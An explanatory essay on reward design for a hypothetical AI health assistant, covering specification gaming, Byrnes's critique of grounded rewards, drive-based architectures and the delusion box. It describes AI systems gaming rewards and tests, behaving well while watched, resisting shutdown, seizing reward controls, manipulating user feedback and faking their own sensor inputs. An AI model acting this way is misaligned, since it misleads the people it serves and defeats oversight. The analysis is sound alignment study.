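The dog trick earns almost 50% more reward than honest training, even though it leaves the user slightly less fit. Counting no more than 10,000 steps a day is the obvious fix, but it only reduces the trick's advantage from 0.43 to 0.03. With this cap, a user who really walked 10,000 steps a day and had a pulse of 62 would score 0.97, slightly more than the dog trick. But to get that score, the assistant would have to persuade a tired person to walk another 1,000 steps every day, while the dog trick takes one message.

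The last row shows a different fault, which the designer may have missed while repairing the first. A cap on sleep would fix it, but no cap will fix the weights. An extra hour of sleep adds 0.05 to the reward, the same as 1,250 steps. Lowering the resting pulse from 64 to 62, which might take weeks of training, adds 0.006, the same as about 150 steps. So the assistant has almost no incentive to improve the only one of the three numbers that is very informative about the user's heart. This imbalance is an unintended result of dividing 60 by the pulse, since that ratio changes very little over the range that matters.

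This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated goal in a way its author did not want. An agent can do this without malice or any understanding of what fitness is. Suppose that each plan's score is the fitness it produces plus some error. Choosing the highest-scoring plan then selects partly for fitness and partly for error, and an agent that can consider more plans will find larger errors. The reward looks sound when the designer tests it because steps and fitness rise together among the plans people ordinarily try, which don't include using the dog.

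There are well-known cases of real systems earning reward without doing the intended task. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, an agent scored points by spinning in circles while on fire and never followed the course. Google DeepMind researchers have studied a coding version, in which a program rewarded for passing a set of tests can get a high score by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success.

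### What the user's feedback would catch

Feedback should catch failures like the dog. When the user spends a day on the sofa and the assistant congratulates them on 20,000 steps, the user says this is ridiculous, and the upper level then has to change something.

If it can only change the weights, it will have trouble. With the pulse weight left at 0.2 and no cap, the dog's walk earns more than honest training unless the weight on steps falls from 0.4 to below about 0.0055, which in effect removes steps from the reward. But Silver and Sutton propose a neural network, which can learn subtler rules. It might learn to count steps only while the user's pulse is raised, so that the dog's walk earns nothing unless the user comes along. They have this kind of incremental, trial-and-error correction in mind, and it would probably work for this fault.

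Other failures would escape the user's notice. Nobody can feel their resting pulse rise from 62 to 64. A running plan that will damage a knee next year may be enjoyable now, and by the time the knee hurts, the assistant will have received a year of reward for it.

The user may also like the wrong thing. Suppose they rate a month of honest training at 0.7 out of 1 because their legs ached, and a month with the counter on the dog at 0.9 because the daily totals were gratifying and they could stay at home. The upper level maximises feedback, so it will keep the settings that reward putting the counter on the dog. The user's satisfaction at the end of a month is a grounded signal of how the month felt, but it is a prejudgement about their long-term health, made with less medical knowledge than that of the experts whom the scheme was supposed to replace.

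The assistant can also influence what the user says. In Silver and Sutton's example of planning, a health assistant considers recommending a gym or a podcast, and its world model predicts how the user's heart rate and sleep will change, as well as the future dialogue with the user. An assistant that can predict the user's reply to each possible message can also choose a message for the reply it will get. If feedback is the agent's real reward, as in the footnote, the agent learns to choose messages this way.

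### Byrnes's critique

Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the scheme fails for a sufficiently capable agent, whichever signals the network selects. Byrnes works full-time on aligning this type of agent and agrees with Silver and Sutton that future powerful AI will probably be of this type.

His first examples use the same fitness goal. An agent with enough power over the user could earn more reward by forcing them to do cardio for ever, on pain of death, and stopping them from switching it off. It could attach their step tracker to a paint shaker, or drug them so that they recorded more sleep. If the goal were good Spanish in five years' time, the agent might copy itself, earn or steal money around the world in case it was useful for hiring tutors, and bribe whoever ran the exam. A phone assistant can at most recommend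 putting the tracker on the dog's collar or taking a sedative. The reward function is the same in both cases, and only the agent's abilities differ.

#### Correcting failures as they appear

Engineers already deal with specification gaming through what Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop". They train the agent and watch what it does. If it does the wrong thing, they switch it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. For the boat, they might add waypoints along the course. Silver and Sutton's upper level more or less automates this routine.

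Byrnes thinks the loop works well today and will for a while, but fails once an agent plans well enough to allow for obstacles. A person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, and an agent that expects its programmers to shut it down or edit it under certain conditions will plan for that too. Its best plan may be to behave well while people are watching and meanwhile acquire resources and copy itself. It might also seize control of the reward itself, which the section on reward tampering covers. He thinks earlier warning signs might not help much, because the engineers would have patched each one and counted the fix as a success.

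Silver and Sutton anticipated a version of this worry. They respond to the familiar story of a machine that turns the whole Earth into paperclips by arguing that signs of human concern could lead to a change in the reward function long before that happened. People likewise change the goals they set for each other when they notice somebody gaming them. Silver and Sutton concede that, as with people, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

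The reply holds only if people become concerned while there is still time to act and the agent does not interfere when they express it. Both conditions hold for a phone assistant and a dog. The first fails for slow damage like the runner's knee, however capable the agent is. The second is doubtful for any agent that gets more reward when nobody complains, and it becomes more doubtful as the agent gets better at predicting and influencing people.

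Byrnes also argues against counting on a capable agent to be kind. Most people have innate social drives that make them care about others and about following norms, and present language models inherit something similar because they take most of their habits from human writing. An agent that learned almost everything from the consequences of its own actions would have neither those drives nor those habits. Byrnes infers that if such an agent seemed kind, it would almost certainly be pretending, unless someone had invented a reward that made it value kindness for its own sake. This is the most speculative part of his critique, since nobody has built an agent of that type with anything like the abilities it assumes. But Silver and Sutton's proposal does move away from human data without replacing the social habits that models learn from it.

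#### Gaming the feedback

In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver imagined a system whose overall goal is to support human well-being and which understands people's signals of happiness and distress. As soon as its paperclips began to upset people, it would switch to a different combination of signals. Silver added that he did not claim to have the answers and an enormous amount of research was still needed. Byrnes replies that if happiness signals are part of the reward, the agent can get more reward by forcing people to produce those signals, or by altering people so that they do.

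Byrnes reconstructs the two-level scheme that Silver and Sutton might have in mind, and admits that he is guessing. In his version, the user has two buttons marked "good" and "bad", and a small learning system uses the button presses to set the weights on 100 real-world measurements. The main agent then maximises the weighted total. Byrnes calls the space of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit", and argues that a clever way of choosing the weights doesn't help if every possible set leads a powerful agent to do something terrible.

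The fitness reward has the same problem on a smaller scale. A positive weight on steps rewards putting the step counter on a dog, a positive weight on sleep rewards giving the user sedatives, and a positive weight on a low pulse rewards giving the user drugs that slow the heart. Any mixture of these three signals rewards at least one of these behaviors.

The picture of 100 fixed weights is too simple, though the argument's conclusion still holds for strong agents. A neural network isn't limited to weighted totals, as the rule about steps and a raised pulse showed, so the space may contain a reward function that would be safe to maximise. The upper level also keeps adjusting the reward, so an agent of modest ability may never get very far with one version before the next arrives. But the user's feedback would have to pick out any safe function from many others that have looked equally good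 so far, and a strong agent whose reward keeps changing has a reason to take control of whatever changes it.

#### Possible repairs

One repair is to add a condition, such as making paperclips without causing any signs of distress. Byrnes expects the agent to find the nearest plan that the condition doesn't rule out, such as preventing people from showing their distress. Another repair is to shorten the horizon. An agent rewarded only for the user's fitness over the next hour has little to gain from seizing power, but it also has no reason to care about the condition of the user's knee next year, and long-term goals were one of the proposal's main attractions. Byrnes thinks that long-term goals are probably necessary for AGI, and that a good reward function probably exists but nobody has found one yet.

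Having people judge plans in advance looks more useful here than Silver and Sutton allow. The suggestion about the dog's collar gets a reward of 1.36 from the measurements, but anyone who read it before it went out would reject it. Raters can often recognise an absurd plan even when they can't recognise a brilliant one. Byrnes points to a similar contrast within Google DeepMind, where the researchers who studied the coding example see strategies that people don't understand as a danger, while Silver and Sutton see them as the main benefit.

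A designer can use both kinds of judgement. The assistant could learn from measured consequences, while a person or another program reviews its proposals and blocks those it objects to. This restricts the assistant much less than allowing only the plans the reviewer thinks best. The reviewer would stop the dog and the sedative, but not a plan that looks sensible and is harmful for reasons the reviewer doesn't know. The most valuable discoveries would also depend on things the reviewer doesn't know.

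### Will commercial pressure force a solution?

In the comments below Byrnes's post, one reader argued that companies will have to solve specification gaming before they can build anything powerful enough to be dangerous. The reader pointed out that AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, succeeded in domains where cheating was hardly possible. Cheating is possible in programming, and in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were gaming their rewards there. A company might set a million AI researchers to work on automating their own jobs. If they produce papers that look good but are wrong, and code that passes its tests but doesn't work, the company's progress will stall until somebody finds a real fix. On this view, companies that want to make money have an incentive to solve this part of the alignment problem.

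Byrnes thought the problems with o3 were minor and that ordinary debugging would soon remove them. (Newer agents still cheat on some tasks, at rates given in the section on testing.) His main reply was that a company can get useful work out of an agent without solving the general problem, by giving a person a reward button. The person tells the agent to earn a billion dollars, say, and presses the button only when the money is in the bank and a waiting period and checks have turned up nothing wrong, so nobody has to define a metric. Byrnes compares this to giving someone an addictive drug and then demanding work in exchange for more. The arrangement makes money until the agent can seize the button.

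The reader objected that keeping people in the loop would destroy most of the value of automation. The objection seems weak in the case of the billion dollars, because the person does none of the work and only checks the result, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The button requires an agent that can learn from very rare rewards, but Byrnes expects any AGI to have that ability.

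They also disagree about how easy it is to check an answer. The reader thinks checking is usually much easier than solving, so people could have AI systems do alignment research and then verify the results. Byrnes thinks the button would fail for this purpose, because the agent would learn to produce whatever convinces the person holding the button. He notes that alignment researchers have disagreed with each other for years, so some of them must find incorrect arguments convincing.

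In this respect, health is more like alignment research than a bank balance. A health company can easily see whether its users renew their subscriptions, and commercial pressure will make it fix any failure that leads them to cancel, including the one with the dog. It has much less incentive to fix a failure that users enjoy, or one that appears after they have left. So the optimistic reader is probably right about failures that customers notice, but feedback would have caught those anyway.

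Another commenter thought the outcome depends on how capable AI systems are when the patches stop working. If patches fail before AI can automate AI research, companies will have to invest in alignment. If they fail only when AI is well beyond that level, there is time to hand alignment research over to AI as well. The dangerous case is in between, where AI can automate research into making AI more capable but can't yet do alignment research reliably. In a further reply, a commenter doubted that companies learn from such failures at all.

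### Silver's and Sutton's work since the paper

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to lead Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for game-playing systems. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, put its value at $5 billion. The company's investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe its planned system as a "superlearner" that discovers all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pre-training. If the company succeeds, it will have built the kind of agent Byrnes worries about, one that lacks the habits language models learn from human text.

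Nobody has published an account of where that agent's rewards will come from. According to the forecasting service FutureSearch (2026), Ineffable had released no paper, benchmark result or demonstration by 26 November 2026, although Silver predicted in October that very strong signs of progress would appear within a year. In the same interview, the company's founders described training agents inside open-ended simulated worlds they call "crucibles", and FutureSearch reports that they will wait for extensive evidence from simulation before putting agents into the physical world.

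Simulation makes the reward much easier to write. The designer of a simulated world has access to its complete state, as in Hibbard's case of complete knowledge, so they can reward a simulated patient's actual recovery instead of a wristband reading. An agent might learn a great deal in simulation about how to pursue goals, but the same reward function can't be computed in the real world, because no one has access to the complete state of a real patient.

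Sutton has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they defend a "big world hypothesis", in which the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations will always need updating. Sutton calls having a goal "a central part of the mind", but the lab's stated aims, such as a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning on 20 watts of power, are about how an agent learns. If the hypothesis is right, it also applies to reward functions. A formula that combines sleep, steps and pulse is an approximation too, so an agent that learns from it will keep encountering new situations where the formula is wrong.

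## Building in drives and deriving goals from them

If every formula for health will turn out wrong in some new situation, a designer can try specifying less of the goal in advance. People who design whole AGI architectures (overall plans of an agent's parts and how they work together) usually build in a few drives and let the agent derive more specific goals as it learns. A drive is a built-in motive, usually to keep some quantity near a set level. For example, a robot with a drive to keep its battery charged doesn't need to be told about the socket in the hall. Once it has learned that sockets restore its charge, reaching that socket becomes a goal whenever the battery runs low, and so does opening any door in the way.

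*A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems*, which starts from an imagined household robot, divides the designer's work into encoding drives, generating specific goals from them, and selecting which goals to act on. The hope is that the drives can be simple enough to be right in every environment, because the agent can learn whatever depends on its circumstances.

### Keeping quantities near a set level

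Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin gave the standard mathematical account of such drives in 2014, in a paper on homeostatic reinforcement learning. (Homeostasis is the way a body keeps its temperature, water and so on within limits.) The agent's internal state is a list of levels h₁, h₂ and so on, each with a set level h*. In the simplest version, the drive is the straight-line distance from the set levels, and the reward is the amount by which that distance falls:

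D(h) = √( Σᵢ (h*ᵢ − hᵢ)² )

reward at step t = D(hₜ) − D(hₜ₊₁)

Suppose an animal has an energy deficit of 3 and a water deficit of 4. Its distance from having no deficits is √(9 + 16) = 5. If it drinks until the water deficit is gone, the distance falls to 3 and the reward is 2. If it eats until the energy deficit is gone, the distance falls to 4 and the reward is 1. Drinking therefore earns twice as much reward as eating, though nobody set either reward by hand. The rewards also change as the deficits change. After the animal drinks, the same meal earns 3 because it reduces the distance from 3 to 0.

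Both orders earn a total reward of 5, but the order matters if later rewards count for less. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, drinking first is worth 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7 and eating first is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the animal drinks first.

This reward resists some of the gaming that ruined the fitness formula. Drinking 8 units instead of 4 overshoots the set level by as much as the animal was short, and earns nothing. Nor does it pay to become thirsty for the pleasure of drinking. Starting from no deficit at all, losing 4 units of water costs 4, and getting them back one step later earns the equivalent of 3.6. Keramati and Gutkin proved the general result. With a discount factor γ below 1, the total reward rearranges to

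Σ γᵗ (Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Dₜ₊₁

The agent can't change D₀, its starting distance from the set levels, so it can only earn more reward by staying closer to those levels from then on.

A straight-line distance still lets an agent trade one need for another, which is awkward when a need has a lethal limit. The designer can reduce this trading by replacing the squares and the square root with higher powers and roots. At the extreme, the distance equals the largest deficit. The animal's distance is then 4, so eating gives no reward and drinking gives a reward of 1.

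### Urges in MicroPsi and OpenPsi

MicroPsi, an architecture that Joscha Bach developed from the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory, has a much longer list of needs. Some are physiological, like food and rest. Some are social, including affiliation (being accepted by a group), nurturing (reducing another agent's suffering) and legitimacy (following norms). Others are cognitive, such as competence and reducing uncertainty.

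Each need works like a tank that gradually runs dry. If v is how full the tank is, from 0 to 1, and ω is the importance of the need, the urge to fill it is

urge = ω (1 − v)²

With ω = 1, a tank that is 90% full produces an urge of 0.01, a half-full one 0.25, and one that is 10% full 0.81. So the agent mostly ignores small shortages, and large ones dominate its behaviour. MicroPsi keeps urgency as a separate number because there may be little time left to satisfy a weak need. For example, a slightly hungry agent may do well to eat now if the kitchen closes in ten minutes.

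The agent learns its specific goals. When something fills a tank, the agent gets a pleasure signal and associates the need with the situation and with what it just did. When something drains a tank, it gets a pain signal and learns a similar association. When the urge returns, it makes those memories easier to recall. An event the agent expects to fill the tank can then become a goal to pursue, and one it expects to drain the tank can become something to avoid. The agent weighs each expected event by how certain it is, how far off it is, and how good the agent is at bringing it about.

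The designer also chooses, for each need, how much pleasure a gain produces and how much pain a loss produces. Different settings are supposed to produce different personalities. For example, an agent should turn out agreeable if affiliation matters a great deal to it and competence very little. But if filling a tank produces more pleasure than emptying it produces pain, an agent that learns from both signals can get more pleasure than pain by deliberately letting the tank empty and then refilling it. Keramati and Gutkin's reward avoids this problem.

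*OpenPsi* (Cai, Goertzel and colleagues) formalised part of Dörner's theory and used it to control a virtual robot in a game. Games are a favourable setting for drives because the designer can decide what satisfies each one.

### Goals as preferred observations

Active inference, a theory of brain function due mainly to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, has no separate reward. The designer writes a probability distribution p*(o) over observations, in which the observations the agent should have are the probable ones. The agent then chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy:

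G = −E[ ln p*(o) ] − (expected information gain)

The first term is large if the plan will probably lead to observations that are improbable under p*. The second improves a plan's score if the agent will learn something about the hidden state of the world by following it.

This is similar to homeostatic reward. If p* is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around each set level, then −ln p* is half the squared distance from the set levels, plus a constant. For the animal with deficits of 3 and 4, half the squared distance is 12.5. Drinking reduces it by 8 and eating by 4.5, so drinking comes first here too. Narrowing the curve for water would give the water deficit more weight.

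Active inference adds the second term. Because of it, a thirsty robot that doesn't know where the water is will open a door to look, even though opening the door doesn't relieve its thirst. With a homeostatic reward, the robot would need to plan ahead or have a separate curiosity drive to do the same.

In this form, the preferences are still about observations, like the four kinds of goal considered earlier. Some versions define them over the hidden states in the agent's model instead.

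### How NARS derives goals and lets them compete

In NARS, a reasoning system by Pei Wang and colleagues, an original goal can be any statement in the system's formal language, such as "the door is open" or "the user is healthy", and NARS tries to make it true. The designer doesn't have to choose quantities with set levels. Wang argued in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012) that an AGI should always have several separately specified goals, some precise and fully achievable, others vague and only partly achievable. "Improve my health" would be a vague goal.

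Derivation works backwards from beliefs. If the health assistant wants the user to be healthy and believes that walking makes people healthier, it derives the goal that the user walks. But it doesn't act on this at once. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang's online book, explains that an agent which did so might reach one goal and find that it had just wrecked a more important one. Instead, the derivation counts as evidence that walking is desirable. NARS records how much of the evidence is favourable, f, and how much confidence the amount of evidence justifies, c, and combines them:

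d = c (f − 1/2) + 1/2

The agent pursues a goal only when d passes a threshold, which a designer can set high for a cautious agent. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and each derivation counts as one full piece of evidence, so that n pieces give a confidence of n/(n + 1). After the derivation from health, f = 1 and c = 1/2, so d = 0.75 and the assistant doesn't recommend walks. It then derives walking again from a goal that the user sleeps well, which raises c to 2/3 and d to 0.83, so it starts recommending them. Later the user's knee begins to hurt, and a third goal, avoiding pain, counts against walking. With two pieces of evidence for and one against, f = 2/3 and c = 3/4, so d falls to 0.63 and the assistant stops recommending walks.

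NARS also gives every goal a priority that decays over time. It works mostly on the goals with the highest priority and discards low-priority ones when memory is full. The ranking of goals is therefore never final, and the top goal at a given moment needn't be one that the designer supplied.

### When a derived goal outlives its purpose

NARS processes a derived goal independently of the goal it came from, so the derived goal can persist after the original is gone, or even conflict with it. Suppose the assistant learns that users who reply promptly also follow its advice, and derives the goal of getting prompt replies. A year later, it may still be sending messages at midnight to get them, even though the messages are ruining the user's sleep.

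Wang calls this goal alienation and argues that any truly intelligent system will have it. An agent with limited memory can't keep track of why it adopted each goal. With limited knowledge, it also can't be sure that a goal is useless just because the original reason for it has lapsed. The designer could allow only goals that the agent can prove consistent with the original ones, but Wang thinks this would make the agent a conventional computer program, which does literally what people ask. He also thinks alienation produces much of what we admire in people. For example, music and games may once have served some other end, but people now enjoy them for their own sake.

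Wang argues convincingly that a good list of original goals is not enough. If goals come from beliefs as well as from other goals, a mistaken belief can lead an agent to derive a harmful goal from a benign one, so Wang concludes that whoever wants to control an agent must attend to its experience too. The inevitability claim is weaker, because there are many options between proving every goal consistent and forgetting where goals came from. For example, an agent could record the origins of the few derived goals that take up most of its effort and recheck those every month. This would take memory and time, but much less than a proof.

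Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) has a mechanism that does something similar continuously. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gives the agent a cost to minimise, with two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The intrinsic cost, IC, measures the agent's discomfort in state s, and learning never changes it. TC is a trainable critic that predicts future intrinsic cost. To train it, the agent retrieves from memory a past state and the intrinsic cost it recorded some time afterwards, then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error between its prediction and that cost. When planning, the agent uses its world model to imagine where sequences of actions would lead, and picks the sequence with the lowest total cost. A state such as "standing next to a socket" has no intrinsic value, but the critic will predict low cost there, so the agent seeks it out.

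Derived goals in this design are predictions, so they can be wrong. If prompt replies stop leading to whatever the intrinsic cost measures, the prediction error will eventually train the critic to stop assigning them value. LeCun keeps the intrinsic cost fixed to prevent the agent's behaviour from drifting.

The correction applies only to situations the agent goes on to experience. If the critic predicts a high cost for swimming because one user caught a cold afterwards, the assistant will stop recommending it and never get the experience that would correct the prediction. An agent's learned values can also fit every training situation and fail elsewhere, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

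### Drives that concern other people

Most of the drives so far have been easy to connect to sensors because they concern the agent's own body. For example, a robot can measure its battery's voltage. But the health assistant's user cares little about the assistant's battery, and the user's health is not something the assistant can measure in its own body.

LeCun's list of possible intrinsic costs includes both types. The cost could be low when the agent has plenty of energy, and also when it perceives joy in nearby humans, which LeCun hopes would motivate empathy. A voltmeter can measure the agent's energy, but someone has to build a detector of joy that keeps working when a capable agent is looking for the easiest way to trigger it.

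AERA, an architecture that a group led from Reykjavik University built in the early 2010s, starts from drives that the programmer supplies. *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language*, by Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, defines a drive as a programmer-supplied goal whose achievement the agent can't observe directly, such as "keep operating successfully". The programmer therefore also writes a top-level model that specifies which observable event counts as success, such as a reward from the agent's owner. The agent learns everything else by building small predictive models from experience, which it runs forwards to make predictions and backwards to derive goals. An earlier technical report by Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), describes an agent that can rewrite much of its own code but not the part that manages its motivations, since an agent that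 could rewrite this part might escape its designers' constraints.

In a test of AERA, an agent called S1 learned to take part in a mock television interview. Two people sat at separate computers and saw each other as avatars across a virtual desk, while motion trackers and microphones recorded their movements and speech. In one experiment, the interviewer asked the other person to move coloured cubes and spheres around the desk. In the other, the interviewer asked about recycling cans, bottles and other objects. S1 started with some basic commands for its arm and voice, a few categories of sensory data, and top-level goals including "pleasing the interviewer" and "getting the interviewee to speak", but no grammar. It watched until it could predict all the main types of event, which took about two and a half minutes in the first experiment and about 20 hours in the second. Then it took over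 either role opposite one of the same people.

S1 learned to hold these conversations using a vocabulary of 100 words, many sentence patterns, pointing, and pronouns that referred back to earlier objects. According to OpenAERA, the project's website, S1 also learned to interrupt by watching a human interviewer cut in to move things along, and it then interrupted a human interviewee to finish within a set time.

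This is good evidence that an agent can derive detailed skills from a few broad goals, but it tested the goals themselves less severely. The programmers counted the interviewer as pleased if the interviewer said "thank you" or asked a new question. An interviewer who gives up on a hopeless answer also asks a new question, so the definition would count that interviewer as pleased too. This flaw did no damage here because S1 learned by watching people who were trying to answer properly, and because it could do little else. An agent that searched more widely for ways to get a new question might find that it could get one by staying silent.

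Conversational agents have the problem with nearly everything that matters to them, because it depends on what another person thinks or feels. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) adapts OpenPsi to such agents by replacing food and rest with needs like competence, affiliation, legitimacy and nurturing. One of its sample agents guides people through meditation. When a student arrives in distress, the agent's need for nurturing rises sharply, and it chooses to empathise and then guide the student's breathing. In a calmer session, it may choose to stay silent because that best serves its needs as a whole.

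Each need has a target band instead of a maximum, so that the agent won't try to "maximize nurturing forever". For the health assistant, this would be better than a reward for every kind message, because the assistant has no reason to send more once the user seems well enough looked after. But a target band doesn't specify how to measure the need. If nurturing is measured by the user's next message, a polite "I'm fine, thanks" satisfies the need whatever state the user is in.

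Mikeda and Goertzel warn of a version of this danger, in which a system learns to simulate compliance while pursuing some other objective. They propose keeping records of its needs and actions that people can inspect. An auditor could see from these records that the nurturing level rose after the polite message, but not whether the user was fine. The architecture is also mostly unimplemented, and they say that it is neither a fully validated theory nor a complete implemented system.

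### Must an agent want to survive?

Because drives about the agent's own body are the easiest to build, a designer may end up with an agent that looks after itself more reliably than it looks after anyone else. Some researchers think self-preservation belongs in the design anyway. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) places it at the base of a hierarchy in which basic drives give rise to more specific ones, such as risk avoidance, and argues that no agent without such drives could succeed in a dangerous, changing world. Minai concludes that people can't expect complete control over an AGI and can hope at most for behaviour that almost everyone finds acceptable almost all the time, as with well-behaved humans and trained animals.

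Minai's evidence is that every generally intelligent creature we know of has these drives. But evolution selected animals for surviving and reproducing, and nobody has to select a health assistant that way. The assistant does need to avoid running out of power during an emergency, but it can derive that from the goal of helping the user, since it can't help from a dead phone. The derived motive should then disappear when switching the assistant off would help the user, whereas a built-in survival drive would remain. This is a reason to leave the drive out, though Wang would add that a derived goal can also become independent, so the agent might still acquire the drive.

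### Several aims or one utility function

Ben Goertzel, who worked on both OpenPsi and the later MetaMo framework, has long opposed building an AGI to maximise a single quantity, partly because of how he understands intelligence. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) treats skill at achieving goals as only one way to measure an intelligent system, along with joy, growth and choice, and argues that no single number or list of numbers captures the whole. He expects practical systems to pursue joy, growth, choice, survival and the discovery of new things at the same time.

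In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe describe an alternative view in which the crux of intelligence is changing oneself to understand the world in new ways, which includes acquiring new goals. A utility function fixed at the start doesn't allow for this. In his essay *Open-Ended Motivations*, Goertzel says work in this spirit gets much closer to the crux of general intelligence than Hutter's theory does.

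MetaMo, which appeared in 2025, is meant to let an agent change its goals without losing its character. Above the ordinary goals sit two "overgoals" that pull in opposite directions. Individuation favours safety limits and a continuous identity, while transcendence favours exploration and growth. An agent with only the first would become rigid, and one with only the second would become reckless. (The same pair appears in Goertzel (2024), *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, which is about AGIs that upgrade their own software and hardware.) To keep the tension from tearing the agent apart, MetaMo requires each update F of its motivational state to satisfy

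d( F(x), F(y) ) ≤ c · d(x, y) + ε, with c < 1

Here x and y are any two motivational states and d is the distance between them. After each update, the distance is at most c times what it was before, plus a small ε. With c = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, two agents that start 1 apart will be at most about 0.15 apart after ten updates under the same conditions. So a small disturbance to the agent's mood or goals can't grow into a large change of behaviour within a few cycles.

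This property is useful, but it doesn't depend on whether the goals are good. The condition makes states that start far apart end up close together. If they end up somewhere bad, it will return a well-motivated agent there as reliably as it corrects a badly motivated one. Mikeda and Goertzel also admit that they haven't yet fully connected the guarantee to the rule their agents use to choose actions.

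That rule shows how hard it is to do without a single number. An agent with eight needs still has to send one message. Theirs scores each possible action a and compares the scores:

Score(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (geometric mean of the considerations in favour under goal i) · Πₖ (1 − Dᵢₖ(a))

Each Dᵢₖ is an objection to the action under goal i, from 0 to 1. Mikeda and Goertzel intend strong objections, especially about safety, to act almost as vetoes. But in the formula as written, an objection cancels only the points under its own goal. Suppose there are two goals, effectiveness and safety, with weights of 0.5 each. A hard run scores 0.9 for effectiveness, but the user has a heart condition, so the run gets an objection of 1 under safety. Its total is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0 = 0.45, which still beats a gentle walk that scores 0.4 on both goals and so totals 0.4. The designer can fix this by entering the objection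 under every goal, or by removing unsafe actions before scoring begins.

Goertzel's argument works better as a case about how to write down the scale for ranking actions than as a case against using a single scale, which his own agents do. Separate aims are easier to inspect and adjust, and bands stop any one of them from growing without limit. That makes extreme behaviour less attractive but doesn't remove the incentive for it. An agent that must never go hungry can always make hunger a little less likely by storing more food.

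### How human social drives might find their target

Humans are the best evidence that a drive can concern other people. Most of us are distressed by a friend's misery, and this response evolved even though evolution had no access to our thoughts. Steven Byrnes criticized grounded rewards partly because AI lacks such drives. He has tried to work out how they arise in humans, most fully in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) and later writings.

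Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. A "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and learns a world model during life. A "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate drives and sends out rewards. The genome can't specify a drive in terms of learned concepts, because a pattern of neurons such as the one that means "my friend is miserable" forms only after birth and differs from one person to the next. A designer who wants to attach a drive to an agent's learned world model faces the same problem.

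His proposed solution uses crude innate signals to find the learned concepts indirectly:

1. The Steering Subsystem has simple built-in detectors that respond to things like faces and human voices.
2. Other circuits learn to predict the Steering Subsystem's reactions from whatever the person is thinking. After enough encounters with real people, merely thinking about someone triggers the prediction "a person is here".
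3. Thinking about another person's pain briefly activates some of the same predictions as being in pain oneself. Byrnes calls these moments little glimpses of empathy.
4. The Steering Subsystem receives both signals together, a person and a flash of pain with no injury to explain it. An innate circuit can respond to that combination with a negative reward, which makes the person want their friend's pain to stop.

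The drive attaches to the concept of a friend because that concept happens to produce the right combination of signals, so no part of the brain has to look the concept up.

Byrnes presents the details as a hypothesis, much of the neuroscience is unsettled, and nobody has yet described the circuit in enough detail to build it. If the hypothesis is roughly right, a designer has a third option besides a hand-written test for pleasing someone and a fixed detector of joy. The health assistant would need a few reliable innate signals, a world model that learns about people, and a period of growing up among real people to connect the signals to the model.

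People also show how such a drive can go wrong. Someone else's pain can feel good to us when that person is a rival, so the designer has to specify whether the agent should find another's pain good or bad, as well as whose pain it should respond to. Detectors for faces and voices also respond to dolls and cartoon characters, and plenty of people have felt sorry for a stuffed rabbit left out in the rain. Yet people can feel very little for a million strangers they know only as a number in a report.

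## Preventing the agent from meeting the goal by altering its own inputs

The health assistant could get the step counter onto the dog only because the user was willing to put it there. If a later version could also install software on the wristband, it could make the band report a resting pulse of 55 every night without the user's help. This would satisfy any goal that depends only on the readings, as well as a drive to keep a measured quantity near its set level.

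### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out what agents modelled on AIXI would do if they could alter their own observations. They put a program d, which they call a delusion box, between the world and the agent. The world produces an observation e, and the agent receives only o = d(e). At first d changes nothing, but the agent can rewrite it as part of any action. The delusion box stands for any means by which an agent can change its observations before they reach it.

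They consider four agents, which all plan by the look-ahead rule given earlier but have different utilities.

The reward-seeker receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It programs the box to replace the reward with 1 and to let everything else through, so it can still see the world and plan in it.

The goal-seeker gets a utility of 1, one time only, when its observations satisfy some condition, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose it needs 10 steps to reach the goal honestly, but a sequence of 3 observations would satisfy the condition, and it could fake that sequence if there were a box that let it alter its own inputs. Reaching the goal honestly is worth 2⁻¹⁰, and faking the sequence is worth 2⁻³ times the probability that the box exists. The agent therefore fakes the sequence if that probability exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%.

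The prediction-seeker gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world is hard to predict, but a box that always outputs the same thing is easy, so the agent switches to the box once it thinks the box is more likely than not to exist.

The knowledge-seeker tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It learns nothing about the world behind the box from an observation it wrote itself, so it has no reason to use the box for long. It is the only one of the four agents that behaves as its designer intended, but its goal is of little use to anyone who wants something other than knowledge. For example, a health assistant of this type would investigate the user's illness thoroughly but have no reason to treat it.

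### When the reward-seeker starts to cheat

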